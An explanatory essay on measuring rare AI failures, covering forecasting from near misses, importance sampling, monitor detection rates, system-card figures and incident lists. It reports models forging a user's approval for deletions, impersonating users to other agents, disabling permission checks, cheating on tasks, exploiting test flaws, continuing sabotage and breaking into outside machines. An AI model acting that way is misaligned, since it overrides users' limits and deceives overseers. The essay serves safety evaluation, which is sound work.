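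A randomised experiment can show that a condition causes failures, and how often the system fails with and without it. Suppose the company with the file-clearing agent finds that the agent skips a required confirmation in 10% of test runs when its instructions conflict with the customer's own rules, and in 1% when they do not. Because the company assigned the conflict at random, it can conclude that the conflict makes the agent more likely to skip the confirmation. If 75% of the test runs include a conflict, the overall failure rate in the test is 7.75%. If only one real job in 1,000 includes one, the agent will skip the confirmation in about 1.01% of its real jobs. Only records of the agent's use can show how often such conflicts occur in real jobs.

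Realistic scenarios do not close the gap between how often a model misbehaves in tests and how often it misbehaves in use. Petrova and Burden asked people with experience of AI to rate a sample of their scenarios for realism, and the average score was 4.1 out of 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90% of the full set and Mistral Large 3 passed 43%. But many of the scenarios involved pressure or attempts to trick the model, and a situation can be realistic without being common. Claude's score therefore does not mean that a user who asks it for a recipe has a one in ten chance of encountering misconduct. Petrova and Burden warn that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use.

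The conditional rates may also change outside the laboratory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a typical test question, which tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would copy itself. They contrast this with a working agent, which might find the news in an email about a software update, among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire-safety policy. The agent would have to notice that the email mattered and work out the implications before it could misbehave.

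Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and found that in 30% of them the model expressed a belief or suspicion that it was in a test or an artificial scenario. The share was 69% in one workplace and 2% in another. The researchers considered estimating how this suspicion affected misbehaviour, but their data could not provide strong evidence.

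## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in a million queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000. After release, a popular system may receive a million queries in a day. Counting failures is of little use at such low rates, so researchers have tried to learn more from each test query, for example by measuring how close the model came to failing on it.

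### From one in a million to one a day

Suppose each query to a system fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and customers send n = 1,000,000 queries a day. The expected number of failures is np, or one a day. The probability of at least one failure in a day is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which comes to about 63%. About 37% of days have no failure, 37% have one and 26% have two or more, and these average out at one a day. Over a week, the expected number is seven and the probability of at least one failure is 99.9%.

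The expected number of failures, np, is almost equal to the probability of at least one failure when np is small. For 10,000 queries, the expected number is 0.01 and the probability is just under 1%. The two separate as np approaches 1, because the expected number can keep rising but the probability can't exceed 1. A company that pays compensation for every lost database needs the expected number, but if even one failure would be unacceptable, it needs the probability of at least one. The formula for that probability assumes that failures are independent, so it gives too high a figure if they cluster, as in the example of the server update.

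In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

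### Two systems with the same average

An average failure rate also does not show how the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour, varies between queries. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 queries on average. In the first, every query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴. In the second, one query in 10,000 always produces a failure and the others never do.

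An evaluator who runs 10,000 randomly drawn queries once each has the same 63% chance of seeing a failure in either system. But the second system is easier to abuse, because anyone who finds its bad query can repeat the failure at will and tell others how to do it. In the first system, a query that has just failed has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing again. The second system may also be easier to repair, since its developer can block the bad query, while the first system has no particular query to block.

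Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three measures that help to separate such cases. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

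1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Before the queries are known, both systems have an aggregate risk of about 63% over 10,000 random queries. The worst-query risk is 0.0001 in the first system, while in the second it is 1 if the bad query is among the 10,000 and 0 if it isn't.

A query's elicitation probability is much easier to find than the fitness of a single organism. An evaluator can sample many answers to the query, or sometimes calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any text it might produce.

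### Forecasting from the closest calls

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test. They reasoned that a model may refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test but come much closer to complying with some than with others. If the cases where it came closest follow a regular pattern, researchers may be able to extrapolate that pattern to a much larger number of requests.

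They first find the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22 and one in two has 0.37. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all queries would score at least as high. For the top score among 1,000 queries, that share is about one in 1,000, and for the tenth it is about one in 100. Next, they fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

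log S = aψ + b

To forecast the worst query among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold step shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight on this scale, each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A model that didn't fail on any of 1,000 test queries could therefore fail about once in 15 tries on the worst query in a million.

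The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. They support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the main evidence for it has to be the accuracy of the forecasts.

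### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers measured the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on typical requests to predict extreme ones.

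The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. This difference matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. When the forecasts were wrong, they were more often too high than too low.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a geometric average factor of more than 2,000. The method is usually right to within a factor of ten but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be very wrong. Larger tests helped, with 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of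 90,000.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business might give an AI assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist a shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A forecast would be most useful where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5. In those cases the errors were larger, at 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

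Measuring the probability of one specific sentence also misses the other ways a model can convey the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a keyword indicating that information. In some cases, no test query produced the keyword in more than half of its answers, but the worst query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

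None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. The researchers expect the line to continue that far, but they have not shown that it does.

### A later test on newer models

The Claude 3 and 3.5 models in these experiments date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Schwarzer and Niekum have since tried the method on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of conversations. They studied a mild behaviour, beginning a reply with an offensive word, and used 44 prompts to forecast its highest probability in larger sets.

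For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true figure, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Bigger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, this factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These factors probably overstate the usual error, since they come from the least favourable deployment size, and 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a related check on a small Qwen3 model. Their average forecast of a similar score was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. The larger tests removed the underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind of error, but did not bring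 the forecast steadily closer to the truth.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the worst underestimates to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When a test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary attempts, and the line continues their pattern. The company with the file-clearing agent would have the same problem if one server in 10,000 had a misleading label. A test on 1,000 servers would most likely include only correctly labelled ones, so it would measure only how the agent's risk varies among those.

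Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. When they first tried it on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved but the models' replies degenerated, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in its training.

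### Importance sampling

Forecasting extrapolates from near misses, while importance sampling deliberately makes failures common and then corrects the estimate to account for that. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small minority and give each of those interviews less weight in the national figure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this technique with others on very small language models. They estimated how often a model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next, given random inputs from a specified distribution. The probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than plain random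 sampling.

They were interested in such tiny probabilities because circumstances can change. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that point to 2032 are very rare today but will be common when that year comes.

Wu and Hilton varied the input and let the model give its single most probable output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the reverse, keeping the query fixed and estimating the probability that a randomly sampled answer is harmful. They draw k answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and calculate

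Q = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a sampled answer, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge rates it harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ) and the altered model with probability q(xᵢ). An answer that the altered model is much more likely to give than the original model is therefore counts for much less.

In a simplified case, a model has one harmful answer to a query, which it gives once in 10,000 tries, while the altered version gives it half the time. Among 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 500 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate. A thousand answers from the original model would have about a 90% chance of including no harmful ones.

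The altered version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. It must also stay fairly close to the original, because otherwise a few answers with very large weights dominate the sum and the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next. Angell and colleagues therefore search automatically for the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

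Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer. However, the researchers checked their figures against 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000, some of which were as low as a few in a trillion.

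### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues also measured how much a test misses when it takes only one answer per query. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. They first recorded the answer each model gave when it chose the most probable token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
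|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figure of 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B counts every request that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, even if the other 9,999 were harmless, so it is not a failure rate. But it does show that most of the requests that looked safe after one answer had a small chance of going wrong. It also separates Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, which had the same score on single answers.

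Another language model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes can distort the result over 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge did better than that. If all of Olmo's flagged answers were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. It may have erred more often on other models, though, so the 74.0% is less certain than the number of samples makes it look. The judge's mistakes also affect estimates made by importance sampling.

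### Small changes of wording

The estimates also depended heavily on phrasing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, as different users might, without trying to trick the models. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

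Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the increase from rewording, but plain sampling confirmed that the increase was real. When sampled 100 times on each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original versions and 61% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording and is a poor guide to the risk of the request in general, which people will phrase in many ways.

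Averaging over many wordings makes the figures more useful. Angell and colleagues put 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and used it to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the researchers divided the rewordings at random, so most requests in the larger group also had versions in the test set. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

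### Models that outsiders cannot alter

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights, and they tested it on fairly small open models that answer in a single turn. Developers of the most capable systems seldom release the weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, only need to send prompts and read replies. They break one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of the replies, generate similar prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, take the most extreme tenth of those replies, and continue. Six such steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a million.

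With this method, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. This applies rare-event estimation to much newer models, though the fault it measures is more costly than dangerous. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so the researchers say the results allow a fair comparison between models but do not estimate rates in real use.

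Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so nobody has to build an unsafe version. Their method pauses partway through a batch of answers and shifts computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Like importance sampling, it still works by producing failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate because causing many severe failures during a test can itself be dangerous. The danger is small when the output is text that only a judge will read, but larger when an agent can delete real files.

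These methods can also give an estimate of exactly zero if the search never finds a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method usually did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An auditor checking a system for catastrophic risks might therefore reasonably choose the less accurate method.

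### Test queries and real queries

All these estimates depend on the queries used to make them. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries and users find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even two sets of queries that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their worst cases. For example, adding two very high-risk queries to a million ordinary ones barely changes the average risk but greatly raises the worst-query risk.

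Past conversations are one source of realistic queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts them off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. This gives useful estimates of common misbehaviour, which OpenAI can compare with rates measured after release. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate to account for this, as importance sampling does. Even that could miss a failure that depends on a tool the earlier model didn't have, because no user would have asked the earlier model to use it.

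## Failure rates of AI systems in use

Once people are using an AI system, its developer no longer has to guess what they will ask it to do. Every run is a sample of real work, and some runs involve situations that no tester imagined. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues on OpenAI's behalf that some failures are discovered only at this stage. But nobody examines every run closely in ordinary use, so a developer also has to estimate how many failures it missed.

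### From a count to a rate

To turn a count of failures into a rate, an evaluator needs to know the exposure, which is the number of runs in which a failure could have occurred, and the chance of detecting a failure when one happens. The definition of a failure also has to stay the same throughout.

Suppose the company with the file-clearing agent has records of a million clean-ups, and the agent did damage in 100 of them. The true failure rate is 0.01%. If the company's monitoring program finds only half of the failures, it will count 50 and report a rate of 0.005%. More generally,

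reported rate = r × d + (1 − r) × f

where r is the true failure rate, d is the chance of detecting a failure and f is the chance of flagging a harmless run by mistake.

If the company knows that d is 50%, it can double its count. If it knows only that d is between 10% and 90%, 50 detected failures could mean 56 to 500 real ones. A drop in d also lowers the count, just as an improvement in the agent would. False alarms push the reported rate up, as they do when an AI judge looks for rare harmful answers. One false alarm in every 10,000 harmless runs would add about 100 to the count here, so people usually need to check what a monitor flags.

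When d is zero, the developer learns nothing from even a very large exposure. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left the bioweapon filters off for eleven months. An absence of alarms during those chats would have been no evidence of safety, because there was nothing to raise an alarm. However, Anthropic had kept the conversations and could search them afterwards. It reported finding no misuse that had given an attacker real help.

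Sheahan's method instead uses a reasoning model to look for signs of failure in how users respond to an AI system's answers. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it misses failures that users don't react to, such as when an agent deletes a file and the user never finds out.

### Developers' figures

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. In fewer than 0.001%, the model planned to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off.

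In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, so it supplied a quotation the user had never written, "Bypass limit for deletes please". In another, the model claimed to be the human user and told a second agent not to ask for confirmation again. A separate safeguard blocked that command. The monitors found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception.

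These rates come from Anthropic's internal traffic, including test transcripts, so customers' experience may differ. They are also rates per completion, and an agent may need hundreds of completions to do one job. If a job takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including a workaround, about 2% of jobs will include at least one. Someone who gives the agent long jobs every day may therefore notice workarounds even if the rate per completion seems negligible.

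The published figures are also upper limits, which makes it hard to compare models. Anthropic gave the same limit of 0.01% for workarounds by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two rates below 0.01% could be equal, or one could be fifty times the other. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 "probably" circumvents restrictions less often than Claude Mythos 5, released in June. It also suspects that Fable 5.1 is slightly more inclined to misreport a user's wishes to other agents, but warns that changes in safeguards and instructions could explain the difference. In Maynard Smith's argument, those changes correspond to a change in environment, and the change of model corresponds to a change in genotype.

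Anthropic's monitors sample different kinds of traffic at different rates, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk report. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a failure rate. If a monitor checks a random 10% of completions and finds workarounds in one in 20,000 of them, the best estimate for the rest is also one in 20,000. But if it checks all of one kind of traffic and a tenth of another, adding the results together without adjusting for the different sampling rates gives the first kind too much weight.

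Sampling is much less useful for catching individual failures. If an agent takes five disastrous actions in a year and the monitor reads a random tenth of its runs, the monitor has a 59% chance of seeing none of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

Some failures go unnoticed even in tests that people are monitoring. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have had access to. This prompted the partner to search its older records, where it found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The system card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models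 Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, d could fall from one model to the next.

OpenAI has published figures for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, its monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and the rate of real failures was lower because many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.01%, because a trajectory may contain many completions and the two companies define failures differently.

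OpenAI could check its monitor against employees' reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 failures and the monitor had caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such failures, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that employees notice, and the monitor may well miss failures that are too subtle for a person to notice.

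### A better-aligned model with more risk

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every measure it had. It also says the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any released so far. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

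Both judgements can be true because a low failure rate is only one part of risk:

expected harm = number of runs × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose an old version of the file-clearing agent does 1,000 jobs a month on test servers. It fails in 1% of them, and each failure costs $1,000 to fix, so the expected loss is $10,000 a month. A new version fails in 0.2% of jobs. The company trusts it with 5,000 jobs a month, many of them on customers' live servers, and its failures cost an average of $5,000 each. The expected number of failures is still ten a month, but the expected loss rises to $50,000.

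Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts wrongly, especially if it is skilled at breaking into computer systems. It often chooses methods that are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and because it is more useful when working alone, people have an incentive to supervise it less. Harder-to-follow methods and less supervision also make it less likely that anyone will notice a failure in time. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

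Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic had spent 24 hours testing the first usable version for misaligned behaviour before allowing wide internal use, but it found the most worrying behaviour only later, through monitoring. It says the worst failures were rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which were hard to imitate in its automated tests.

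One test offers some evidence that the model's failures had become rarer. It places a model partway through a difficult task, under time pressure and with no person to consult, where destructive shortcuts are tempting. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates cover two opposite kinds of failure. The card divides Mythos Preview's 0.8% into 0.3% for destructive actions and 0.5% for ineffectiveness, which includes giving up before looking properly for a safe solution. The drop from 25.0% to 0.8% therefore doesn't show how much rarer destructive actions became. Another AI model simulated the results of every command, so none of these figures is a failure rate for real use.

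Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, under at least one condition. Outside testers gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research, and checked whether it would continue. Opus 4.6 continued in 3% of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12%, and a later version in 7%. The testers were unsure whether this situation would arise in real use, since the model would first have to start the sabotage itself. Even so, a model can fail less often than its predecessor overall but more often in some unusual situation.

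Risk can also rise when only the exposure changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes that making Fable 5 generally available opened new pathways to harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar effect of greater ability, in which a model trained to work for long periods has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI found that this model could keep trying until it got past obstacles where earlier models gave up, so the earlier models had cleaner records on such tasks partly because they were less persistent.

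### Incident databases

Most people hear about AI failures from individual reports, which several organisations collect. Petrova and Burden note that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count for 2025 passed that total before the year ended. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems in those years or what share of the failures was reported.

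Reported incidents could have risen by 56% even if AI systems became safer. If people used AI systems three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, and the chance of a failure being reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by almost half. If use tripled and journalists also became twice as likely to report a failure, incidents per use fell by about three-quarters. But systems could also have become more dangerous, if people grew used to minor failures and stopped reporting them.

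A total number of incidents is also a poor measure of how much harm AI systems cause, because it counts very different events equally. Among recent harms, Petrova and Burden mention the suicide of a 14-year-old after months of conversations with a chatbot, and an airline's legal liability for a fare policy that its chatbot had made up. Each would add one incident to the total.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a narrower list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and it listed 44 at its last update. METR scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The consistent definition makes the list more useful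 for studying what agents do when they fail. The list still has no denominator, because its cases come from system cards, private reports by companies and METR's own tests, which differ in how much agent use they cover.

No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable its monitors or erase the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because the collection method favours failures that leave traces, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list.

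### Miles driven without a driver

Driverless cars come much closer to having a proper failure rate. A car records every mile, a crash is fairly easy to define, and US regulators require companies to report serious crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

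American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The cars would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20%, if it was close to that of human drivers, because that precision takes nearly 100 deaths.

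Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has enough data to estimate its rates of less severe crashes. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but it published its methods, and the reductions are too large to be due to chance.

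We can learn very little about deaths from the same mileage. At the national rate for human drivers, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a roughly even chance of recording none. Waymo has driven much farther since then, which will gradually make a direct comparison possible. The national rate is also an imperfect standard because it includes fast rural roads that a city taxi seldom uses.

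An analyst can instead use injuries to estimate deaths. If driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, they will probably have fewer fatal ones. This assumes that about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for both. A driverless car might almost never misjudge a junction but still have some rare fault, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at high speed, that causes most of its fatal crashes and barely shows in its record of minor ones.

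The comparison also shows that detection depends on severity. People often don't report a scraped bumper to the police, but deaths are rarely missed. A researcher who compares police records of human crashes with a company's complete logs will therefore make the driverless cars look worse than they are. For AI agents, the most serious failures may be the hardest to find, because an agent that sabotages software does the most harm if nobody notices.

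### How far an absence of incidents reassures

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic defines as the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

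How much a few weeks without a visible incident should reassure an evaluator depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause one in that time. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, and that a safe model would have no chance of causing a visible incident. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of causing one, the uneventful weeks reduce the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1.1%. If that chance was only 10%, the probability falls only to 9.1%.

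The second case seems closer to the truth for sabotage, because many of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered are slow, such as hiding a weakness in computer code or corrupting the data that developers will use to train a later model. Their effects might not appear for months. Even ordinary misconduct can take a long time to notice. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out that the earliest of the company's cybersecurity-evaluation incidents in 2026 went undetected for about three months. A few weeks without a visible incident are still useful evidence, but more for ruling out frequent, open failures than for ruling out sabotage.

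Comparing incident counts between models can mislead if the models were tested differently. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. But METR had used different software for the two models and had not looked for cheating in the same way, so part of the increase may have come from better detection. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, although METR warns that this comparison was not rigorous either.

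These and other examples led METR to suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed similar misbehaviour. It recommended raising the share of coding-agent work that Anthropic monitored from 10% to nearly 100%, and testing the monitors by deliberately trying to get past them. The second step would provide an estimate of d, at least for the kinds of failure that the testers thought to try. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though the only changes that came out of its check were to the wording of one minor point.)

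In a later assessment of several companies, described in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR considered real incidents and any "noteworthy absence of evidence", but put little weight on benchmarks designed to measure propensities. That choice is defensible when models may recognise a test, but it makes the quality of monitoring in real use more important.

METR also objected that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals of its own. Without a threshold, a developer can describe almost any rate as low enough. If Anthropic had set one before looking at the results, such as one confirmed cover-up in a million jobs, its monitoring could have disproved the claim.

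## What can be learned from a single incident

A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, but investigators can examine one incident far more closely than a million routine runs. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. The company at first mainly blamed a faulty set-up, but six weeks later it concluded that the models' conduct was also misaligned. Much of the new evidence came from restarting the recorded runs partway through, which a biologist could not do with the infant in Maynard Smith's example.

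### Four incidents in misconfigured tests

Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look. But the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using.

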